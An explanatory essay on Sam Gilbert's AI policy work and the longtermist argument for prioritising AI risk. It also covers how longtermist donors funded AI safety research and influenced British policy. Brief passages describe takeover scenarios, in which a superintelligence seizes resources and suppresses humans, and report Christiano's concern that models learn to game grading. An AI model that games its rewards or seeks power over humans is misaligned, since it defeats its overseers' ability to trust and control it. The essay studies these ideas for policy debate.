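# Sam Gilbert, longtermism and AI risk priorities

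## What Sam Gilbert has published on AI and its risks

Sam Gilbert is an entrepreneur and researcher who writes about the economic and policy implications of digital technology. He was the first employee and chief marketing officer of the insurance start-up ManyPets, and previously held senior posts at the data company Experian and the bank Santander. In 2021 he published *Good Data*, a book defending the social uses of data. He is an affiliated researcher at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, formerly the Bennett Institute. His profile page there, *Sam Gilbert*, lists his research interests as the policy implications of generative AI and the political legitimacy of big technology companies, particularly Meta.

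Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral priorities of people alive today. The philosopher William MacAskill argued for it in *What We Owe the Future*. According to Prospect magazine, he is best known as a proponent of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

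The ten key publications listed on Gilbert's profile deal with data ethics, online safety, cryptocurrency, the metaverse, well-being during the pandemic, targeted advertising, the legitimacy of social media companies and generative AI. None is about longtermism, effective altruism or existential risk. In his work on AI, he comes closest to these subjects in one sentence of an October 2023 policy brief, where he and the legal scholar Ann Kristin Glenster acknowledge the debate about existential risk from AI and decline to enter it.

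### *Good Data* and the power of platforms

Gilbert was writing about the risks of technology before generative AI became a public issue. In *Good Data* (2021), he set out to answer what he saw as extreme pessimism about data and the companies that collect it. His main target was the theory of surveillance capitalism, popularised by the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff. He summarised the theory in *An optimist's view* (2022), an interview for the human rights podcast The Rights Track. In his summary, companies such as Google and Facebook gather data about people's lives online, analyse it and sell it to advertisers, and critics hold that this takes something from individuals for private gain and subjects them to surveillance.

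Gilbert replies that the same data could do a great deal of public good, and that businesses mostly use it for banal purposes like selling trainers. His favourite example is search data. Bill Lampos and colleagues at University College London built a model from searches for COVID symptoms, and Gilbert told the podcast that it predicted outbreaks 17 days earlier than conventional methods. He also pointed to Raj Chetty's group at Harvard, which used anonymised tax records to study social mobility in America. In a statement for the Bennett School of Public Policy's *New book on an optimist’s guide to our digital future* (2021), he argued for treating data as a common resource and for reforming big technology companies without destroying the benefits of their products. He also defended targeted advertising, saying in the Bennett School's *Even annoying ads can be good for us* (2021) that it lets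 start-ups and local businesses compete with large incumbents.

He does worry about the power of these companies, but for a different reason from Zuboff. With the philosopher Amanda Greene, he developed the idea of "empowering power", meaning platforms' power to enable other people to do things they could not do before. He told The Rights Track that he and Greene find this more morally concerning than the companies' market position. Around 2011, commentators celebrated Twitter and Facebook for helping people protest against repressive regimes. A few years later, empowering users had disastrous consequences in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Gilbert therefore wanted governments to regulate online harm more than data collection or advertising, and he called Britain's Online Safety Bill far from perfect but "directionally right".

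In the interview, he described himself as a conditional optimist, a term he took from the economist Paul Romer. Conditional optimists think good things can happen if people do the necessary work, rather than blindly hoping for them. For Gilbert, that work includes opening data to researchers while minimizing the risks to privacy. Longtermism did not come up in the interview, and his optimism about search data does not imply a view on it.

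### The 2023 brief and the debate it leaves aside

Gilbert turned to AI policy in October 2023. In *Generative AI*, Glenster and Gilbert (2023) asked what the United Kingdom would need to raise its productivity with systems that produce text, images, audio and video. Glenster was then a senior policy adviser at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and a specialist in information technology law.

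Glenster and Gilbert begin by defining AI narrowly, as computer systems that can improve themselves without explicit instructions by making inferences from patterns in data. Their examples are everyday ones, such as the software that orders a social media feed, places adverts or classifies medical images. They "recognise the debate" over whether AI research could lead to "machine superintelligence that poses an existential risk to humanity", but they "do not enter into it here". Their one stated reason is that AI safety was already the focus of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce. In support, they cite the government's announcement that the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth would lead the taskforce.

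In the next sentence, the two authors acknowledge "important critiques" of how AI systems can reproduce bias and injustice. Here they do take a position, at least in outline, by treating it as given that all AI should be responsible AI. Their glossary defines AI safety as efforts to prevent AI from causing serious harm to humanity, and responsible AI as developing and deploying AI in a way that is fair, transparent, trustworthy and accountable to society. The brief has a full section on responsible AI but none on AI safety as the glossary defines it.

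A reader can infer very little from this passage about how large Glenster and Gilbert think the risk is. They introduce the point about the Taskforce with "not least because", which implies that they had other reasons, but they do not give them. Someone who thought superintelligence a grave danger could have written the passage, reasoning that a specialist body was dealing with it, and so could someone who thought the debate a distraction from productivity policy. The text also doesn't distinguish Gilbert's opinion from Glenster's.

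Glenster and Gilbert return to the subject briefly when they discuss obstacles. They reproduce a list of twelve challenges from a House of Commons committee's interim report of July 2023, which starts with bias and privacy and ends with "the Existential challenge". They then write that they are "not negating the importance of AI safety", but will consider only risks that hinder the use of generative AI for productivity. This is their clearest statement of the brief's limits, which they base on its purpose. They don't claim that the other risks are small or improbable, and elsewhere they suggest that British researchers might usefully develop AI safety products.

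### What Glenster and Gilbert recommend

Their main economic argument is that Britain should apply existing foundation models widely and give up hope of leading the world in building new ones. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as GPT-4, that other developers can build products on.

Glenster and Gilbert's case against building foundation models in Britain is largely about money and computing power. Training a single model took thousands of specialised chips at about $10,000 each. Britain had little computing capacity of this kind in 2023. The £900 million supercomputer the government had announced would not be ready until 2026, and none of the three big American cloud companies had suitable clusters of chips in the country. British venture capital came to $31 billion in 2022, against $235 billion in the United States. The two also doubted that the models would be worth building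 even if Britain could do it. Most developers trained their models on the same openly available data, and Meta had just released a powerful model, Llama 2, for others to use commercially. Prices might well fall until foundation models became a commodity.

Products built on top of these models need less capital, and Britain already had strengths in financial technology, health technology and cybersecurity. But Glenster and Gilbert expected the largest gains to come from changes in how ordinary firms produce things, and they compared generative AI with assembly lines and just-in-time production. Their best example was software. They wrote that AI tools already let developers write code up to 55% faster, and that people with no programming training could now build increasingly sophisticated applications.

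They acknowledged weak points in this case. The digital innovations of the previous 15 years had made no discernible difference to measured UK productivity, and Google search data suggested people were using ChatGPT mainly for job applications and homework. Gilbert also had a commercial interest in the field. The brief includes a case study of the entrepreneur Ankur Shah, who was using generative AI to review insurance products, and a note discloses Gilbert's involvement in the project.

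Because only a minority of firms make good use of the digital tools they already have, Glenster and Gilbert put the spread of knowledge and access ahead of everything else. They recommended:

- lobbying the large cloud companies to set up clusters of AI chips in the UK, so that bodies like the National Health Service could run models without sending sensitive data abroad
- tax credits for businesses that apply generative AI to their existing operations
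- prizes for useful methods that teams and individuals discover inside organisations
- changes to school and university teaching, including courses in building software with language models

They left open how protectionist the state should be. It could favour British suppliers and challenge foreign takeovers, an approach Hogarth had named "AI nationalism", or it could try to attract foreign founders with visas and tax incentives. Either way, they thought the country needed new legislation.

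The British government had chosen to rely on five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and to let each sector's regulator apply them. Glenster and Gilbert called these principles "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". The principles were not legally binding, so most businesses had little incentive to follow them, and the more than ten regulators handling digital technology might make contradictory rules. Glenster and Gilbert proposed an AI Bill, further laws for particular sectors, more resources for regulators and a central AI office to coordinate them. Until Parliament could act, they suggested voluntary standards, such as an engineering standard on transparency.

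They wrote that legislation should forbid high-risk uses of generative AI, such as operating critical infrastructure, where a failure could threaten human safety. So they did not leave every question of safety to the Taskforce. But the danger they describe comes from people putting an unreliable system in charge of something important. It does not depend on superintelligence, so a government could accept the ban without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

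### The risks they list

Glenster and Gilbert start with three threats to the adoption of generative AI. Businesses and the public might distrust the technology so much that they reject it. Lawmakers might restrict it too heavily. And the models might remain unreliable because they "hallucinate", or make up information. Two of the three are risks to the use of AI. This is an unusual way to begin a discussion of AI risk, but it follows from a brief about productivity.

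They then go through the harms that people most often associate with generative AI, and say that the list is not complete:

- violations of privacy, personal data and intellectual property, including the copying of protected work to train models
- unreliable results, and hidden or unacceptable uses, where nobody can see how a system works or hold anyone to account for it
- deepfake images, audio and video, which people without technical skills can now make
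- damage to the environment
- training data in which dominant viewpoints are over-represented
- racist, sexist and ableist stereotypes, along with abusive or dehumanising language that could cause psychological harm
- biased and possibly illegal decisions, especially in social services, policing and education

Glenster and Gilbert think the cumulative effect is to erode trust in the technology and in society generally. An appendix adds the risks of job losses in customer service, administration and the creative industries, of a few companies monopolising foundation models, and of a flood of cheap misinformation. It also notes that users can run open-source models on their own machines, outside the developer's controls, which recalls Gilbert's earlier worry about what platforms enable people to do. Glenster and Gilbert report that people had already used one image generator to create child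 sexual abuse material, and they warn that language models could help criminals and extremists scale up fraud and radicalisation.

Neither list includes human extinction or the loss of control over AI systems. This is weak evidence of what Glenster and Gilbert think about these risks, because they had said beforehand that they would leave such questions out.

### Later work on generative AI

With Shah, Gilbert also wrote an e-book for business readers, *Generative AI: An Executive Guide*, which went on sale in the same month as the policy brief. Its "Risks and Safety" part is advertised as covering the risks to an organisation that adopts generative AI, from the technology's shortcomings to questions of ethics and safety.

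Existential risk appears again in *Generative AI in Grant Applications*, a white paper Wooding and Gilbert (2025) wrote for a Danish research foundation about how foundations should respond when scientists use AI to write funding proposals. Early on, they observe that the public has "longstanding fears about job displacement and existential risk from AI" and now also seems increasingly concerned about the use of creators' data, low-quality AI content online, and the water and electricity that models consume. They do not say whether the fears are justified, and existential risk plays no part in the rest of their argument.

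The white paper draws on a workshop in October 2024 with almost 100 scientists. Of the 88 who answered a survey beforehand, 30 had used generative AI to prepare grant applications, mostly for editorial tasks such as phrasing and grammar. Their main concern was that the models invent facts and make reasoning errors. When the participants voted on possible rules, the most popular would make applicants fully responsible for their applications, whatever help they had from AI. A ban on using AI for the first draft got eleven votes against and none in favour. Wooding and Gilbert used these results to draw up a policy that allows most uses of AI and requires applicants to disclose them.

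Wooding and Gilbert are also more cautious about one piece of evidence than the 2023 brief was. They note that the claim that AI helps developers write code 55% faster comes from GitHub, which sells such a tool. They group it with other "self-serving claims" that may exaggerate the benefits, and put more weight on a study that found a gain of 26%. They treat wider objections to the technology much as the brief did. In a footnote, they acknowledge serious ethical and legal critiques of generative AI, then say that the workshop and the paper are based on the assumption that settled norms will emerge from court cases, regulation and public debate.

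Gilbert's more recent work stays close to these themes. In 2026 he and Wooding published a report on generative AI and scientific creativity. He also wrote reflections on *Good Data* and generative AI for the book's fifth anniversary, and StateUp, a consultancy he advises, summarised them on its website. The summary is about what happens once AI companies have absorbed human knowledge on a large scale, and how governments and companies could turn that shared input into national capability and prosperity. StateUp considers intellectual property law, taxation and data regulation only part of the answer. The only conflict it describes is local opposition to data centres, and it asks what would make AI infrastructure a net contributor to the communities that infrastructure depends on.

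## The longtermist argument for putting AI risk first

Glenster and Gilbert left the debate about existential risk from AI to others. Longtermists consider it a central question, for reasons that begin with three premises in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Plant's (2023) review of the book lists them: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better.

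MacAskill (2020) had defended similar premises in an earlier talk at Harvard. He asked his audience to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a path, then getting a video call from someone a hundred years in the future who had cut a hand on it. He thought nobody would say that the date of the injury made it unimportant. On the possible number of future people, he noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humans about 800,000 more. He expected the most resistance to the claim that we can affect the very long run. He compared this to a swimmer pushing against a liner bound from London to New York, who could send it to Venezuela by pushing for about a day.

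MacAskill uses these premises to argue that the long-term future is *a* key priority, one of several. Someone could accept that and still give most of their money to fight poverty. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines strong longtermism as a further claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. According to this view, every option in those decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which starts roughly a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. "Good" here means the benefits we can expect given what we know when we choose.

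Plant doubts that the three premises support even the weaker claim. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it does not follow that helping them is a key moral priority. A longtermist still has to show that working to improve the long run achieves more than the alternatives.

### From the far future to AI

The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. If people can make a bad persistent state less likely, the benefit does not fade.

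They think artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in almost every field, could create such a state in two ways. It might improve itself rapidly, seek resources and protection from interference, and kill or permanently suppress the humans who stood in its way. Or an authoritarian government might build it first, use AI police and soldiers to end all opposition, and eventually hand power to a machine with the ruler's goals. Software can copy itself and does not age, so either regime could last as long as civilisation.

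AI is only one candidate for longtermists' top priority. MacAskill organised his 2020 talk around climate change, civilisational collapse through war or pandemics, and changes in moral values. To put AI first, a longtermist needs to believe that the risk from it is unusually large or unusually easy to reduce.

The best-known estimates of existential risk come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 6 (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he recalled his figures for individual risks: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord's AI figure combined a 50% chance of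 human-level AI arriving by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it did.

In the 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his numbers had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he called developments in AI mixed. He said language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents from them. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

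He now expects advanced AI much sooner. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. He had previously given even odds of human-level AI, a less demanding threshold, by 2120. If he kept the 20% and treated human-level AI this century as nearly certain, his old method would give a risk close to 1 in 5. He has not published that revision. He now favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

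Other people's estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5%. All of these estimates are personal judgements, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on.

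### An expected-value calculation

Greaves and MacAskill's argument works with a much lower risk than Ord's. They compare two ways of spending $100 by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, and $100 by at least 1 in a trillion. The last step is to multiply this reduction by the number of lives at stake. The first three rows below use their estimates of that number, and the fourth uses the roughly eight billion people alive today.

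| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate: life stays on Earth) | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 8 × 10⁹ (people alive today) | 0.008 | about a third as many |

The result depends mostly on the number of future people. Replacing the 0.1% risk with Ord's 10% would multiply the benefit by 100, but moving from the restricted estimate to the main one would multiply it by ten billion. The main estimate is so high because it includes the possibility of space settlement and conscious digital minds. Even a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives.

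Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics. On the restricted estimate, $100 saves 0.00003 lives through asteroid detection and 0.02 through pandemic preparedness, both fewer than it would save through bednets. Of the three causes, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets on every estimate. But the AI figures are supported by the least evidence. The cost and sky coverage of NASA's asteroid survey are known, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

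The result also depends on how much others already spend. Greaves and MacAskill call neglect "crucial" to their argument and are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

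### Whether possible people count

Plant's main objection to the first premise is that most people of the far future are hypothetical. Almost all of them will exist only if we act in certain ways, whereas a stranger on another continent exists whatever we do. Many philosophers think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people. If they are right, extinction would be terrible for those it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. The bottom row of the table would then apply, and bednets would be the better choice.

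MacAskill rejects this view and argues for the Total View, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so adding happy lives makes the world better. Plant objects that MacAskill presents the premises to a general audience as simple and uncontroversial when philosophers "disagree furiously" about them. He does not claim to refute MacAskill.

Greaves and MacAskill have a reply that works especially well for AI. An AI regime or an immortal dictatorship might settle the stars and have an enormous population, so preventing it would improve the lives in a large future without changing their number. One doesn't need the Total View to think that is good. But Greaves and MacAskill say the population might consist almost entirely of AIs, so the reply requires AIs to have moral status.

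The argument also faces the non-identity problem. Policies change who is born, so a better future would contain different people, and no particular person would be better off for it. Plant concludes that, strictly speaking, we cannot make future people's lives go better. Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning would also count against climate policy, which changes who is born too, even though governments ought to prevent climate damage.

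They concede that the argument fails if future wellbeing counts for even modestly less simply because it comes later. Almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount, but economists are divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that the discount rate should be zero.

### How long the future would last

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that preventing a catastrophe now would secure a vast future. In *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Harris describes the paper's target as the belief that making extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of limited resources. Thorstad points out a problem for people who think the risk is very high. If it stays high, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this century.

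If the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 in every century, humanity will survive five more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average to six, a gain of one century. The gain would be the same if the risk were 1 in 3 or 1 in 100, because removing a higher risk is more likely to prevent extinction but preserves a shorter future. At ten billion lives a century, five centuries contain 50 billion lives. Using that number in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, $100 spent on AI saves 0.05 lives, which is twice as many as the same money spent on bednets would save, instead of 4,000 times as many.

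The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Ord hopes for something like this, and expects the necessary norms, treaties and institutions to take decades. Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported, particularly when its defenders do not argue that AI itself would make the world safe. He also criticises longtermists' models, which, according to the summary of his paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, omit relevant parameters and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

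A longtermist does not have to be confident about the time of perils. If there is a 1% chance of lasting safety with 10¹⁴ lives to follow, $100 still saves about one life in expectation, 40 times as many as it would if spent on bednets. But the argument then depends on an outcome that probably won't happen.

### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill regard this kind of reliance on unlikely outcomes as one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always recommends such gambles.

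One defence is that the alternatives are worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize than the one before. A theory that avoids fanaticism must at some point reject a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize is, which also seems unreasonable.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities are not that small. People wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and by their figures, spending $1 billion has a greater chance than that of preventing an AI catastrophe. This argument is stronger for a government than for a private donor. A gift of $10,000 would change the risk by about one in ten billion, and they admit that the case is less clear at that scale. The argument also doesn't cover the main estimate of 10²⁴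 lives, which depends on further speculation about space and digital minds. They offer the restricted estimate partly for readers who share this worry.

### Cluelessness

The third premise, that we can make future lives go better, faces the problem of cluelessness, which is that we may be unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a shopping trip can change who is born centuries later. They think such effects cancel out when we compare trivial choices, because we have no reason to expect them to favour either choice. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to say that it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

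The problem is harder when it involves considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to help the future by forcibly spreading Christianity, unaware of how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we still have to choose using the information we have, and that society could pay for research or save money until it knows more. But some AI policies might backfire. Ord, who supports a moratorium on superintelligence, told Wiblin that it could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it ended.

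Plant also thinks the historical evidence for lasting influence is weak. MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he argues might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant suspects that others would have had the same ideas within decades. Bringing the end of slavery forward by even 300 years would be a magnificent achievement, but it would be little evidence that people can influence the future a million years from now.

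Greaves and MacAskill calculate that funding bednets would do more good than reducing AI risk if the future held 10¹⁴ people, the risk from AI were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that risk. They call this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. They conclude by naming cluelessness, fanaticism and the cost-effectiveness figures as the weakest points in their case.

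### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these problems by leaving the far future out. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), they use the method American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They apply it to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and count only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people.

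Shulman and Thornley expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate that official guidance uses, the benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

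This is consistent with the table above, where AI spending is less cost-effective than bednets if only living people count, because the two comparisons use different standards. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety work costs about $12,500 for each present-day life it saves. A donor who could save a life for $4,000 with bednets should prefer them, but a government that will pay $7 million to prevent a road death should consider AI safety work good value.

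The 0.1 percentage point figure is the argument's weak point. Shulman and Thornley offer it as a plausible judgement and say that a full defence would need more space, though even with the harsh discount rate the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points. Their budget matters more for the question of priorities, because it allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of itemised costs of about $320 billion, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. Their argument therefore supports spending far more on AI risk than governments did, but it doesn't support putting AI first.

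Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists should want governments to use cost-benefit analysis. Taken literally, the longtermist argument would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, such as sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and would leave longtermists free to persuade the public to pay for extras such as refuges.

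### MacAskill's change of focus

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considered the right priorities in AI safety still unclear and recommended building up research on it. By 2025 he had reorganised his work around AI. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI was "the really big thing to focus on" because he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an "intelligence explosion" in which AI capabilities and technology advance extremely fast.

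This reversed his position in 2017, when he was sceptical that we live at an unusually important moment in history. He thought that would be a remarkable coincidence, and that technological progress had been steady for a century. He now thinks that people who reasoned from the details of trends in COVID, solar power and AI predicted better than those who relied on such general considerations. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, did not share many of his views.

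MacAskill calls his new field "AGI preparedness" (AGI means AI as capable as humans). Its premise is that AI might produce a century of technological progress in a decade while human institutions work no faster than they do now. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He wants to find problems as important as AI takeover that fewer people are working on, and one of his main proposals is to help governments start using AI advice quickly. He also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion.

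If timelines are shorter, the case for prioritizing AI depends less on longtermism. If human-level AI may be only a few years away, most of the people it would first affect are already alive, so people can worry about it without caring about the far future. Plant made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that the arrival of GPT-4 had made AGI seem "a very present concern". MacAskill still considers the long run when choosing which AI problems to work on. He starts by asking what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, and told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue".

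## How far longtermism has shaped AI funding and policy

By the time MacAskill turned to AI, donors who shared his views had been paying for research on AI risk for about a decade. Critics say this money changed what governments worry about and drew attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The evidence for the funding is strong, the evidence that it influenced governments is mixed, and there is little evidence so far that it has distracted people from present harms.

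### Who paid for the early work

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to two small research groups: Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Larger sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a programme on AI risk soon afterwards and quickly became the main funder. By 2023 it had granted $330 million.

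When Open Philanthropy announced that Alexander Berger would become co-chief executive, it divided its grants into two portfolios and put AI and pandemics in the longtermist one. Staff judged those grants roughly by how much each one raised the chance of a good future lasting a very long time. The foundation admitted that it might not learn for decades whether some of the key premises were right.

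Longtermism also influenced people's careers. For *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott interviewed people working on AI safety. One graduate student had doubted the arguments because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but he changed his mind after thinking about population ethics and the value of future people's welfare. Others in the effective altruism movement were less convinced, and one donor to malaria charities called longtermists' expected values "kind of like magic numbers".

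The FTX Future Fund was a second, short-lived source of money. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for it, and MacAskill was an adviser. It launched in February 2022 to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million of that, less than biological risks ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). The AI grants included $5 million for a research assistant built on language models and up to $250,000 to repeat the 2016 survey of AI researchers from which Greaves and MacAskill took their 5% figure. MacAskill and the rest of the fund's team resigned that November, the day before FTX went bankrupt.

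Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has increased its spending on AI very quickly. The figures for 2024 onwards come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical safety, security and building up the field.

| Funder and period | Money for work on AI risk |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 to 2023 | $330 million |
| FTX Future Fund, February to June 2022 | $20 million |
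| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1 billion expected |

The foundation committed more in August 2026 than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Some of the early money also went to companies building AI. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. Kessler (2024) notes in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* that Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn provided much of Anthropic's initial funding. People who worry about AI risk still argue about the OpenAI grant. According to Campos and Schiff, some think it sped up the technology they feared. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given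 Open Philanthropy some say in how the company treated safety.

### Reasons that do not depend on the far future

Funders now use the word "longtermism" less. Open Philanthropy gave its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team a new name that refers to global catastrophic risks. *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* lists similar changes elsewhere, including a Longtermism Fund that became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and suggests that the new language might attract more money to the same causes.

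The reasons for the funding have changed too, which suggests that the change is more than public relations. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, the world is not ready, and charities need time to grow before an expected wave of new donations. It doesn't mention future generations. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument shows that someone can support much of this work for the sake of people already alive, so a funder could drop longtermism and keep most of its grants.

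Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 does not rely on longtermism either. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Nearly everyone a takeover that soon would harm is already alive. He worries that developers reward models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

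Christiano's warning does not depend on a longtermist premise, but longtermist money helped build the field in which he became prominent. Campos and Schiff name him as one of three people whose outlook shaped the field from 2015, along with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme.

### The British government's turn to AI safety

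Glenster and Gilbert left the question of AI safety to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which is a good test of whether this field influenced governments. Ministers set up the taskforce in 2023 and called it a "start-up inside government". Christiano sat on its advisory board. That November, the government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

One fairly clear link between longtermist donors and the summit is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech the week before the summit, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

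Three of the summit's four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, which they thought existing international and national processes could handle better.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned bias, privacy and disinformation. Every danger they described could affect people alive today, and their case did not rest on how many people might live in the future.

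It is harder to say what the government would have done without the donors. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher in the field, had left Google to warn about AI. Both would have pushed ministers towards the subject anyway. The longtermist money most plausibly meant that when ministers wanted advice, a group of researchers already had a detailed account of extreme risks and proposals for testing models.

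The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasised the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are also among the harms Glenster and Gilbert listed. Ministers were now justifying the institute on grounds of national security and crime, which matter whatever one's view of the far future.

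Other legislators were less receptive. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised the risk of extinction in a 2023 speech, but that the EU's AI Act does not mention it. CEPS concludes that alarmism had not swayed EU regulators. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee did not rule out catastrophic risks, but thought them less likely than cyber-attacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

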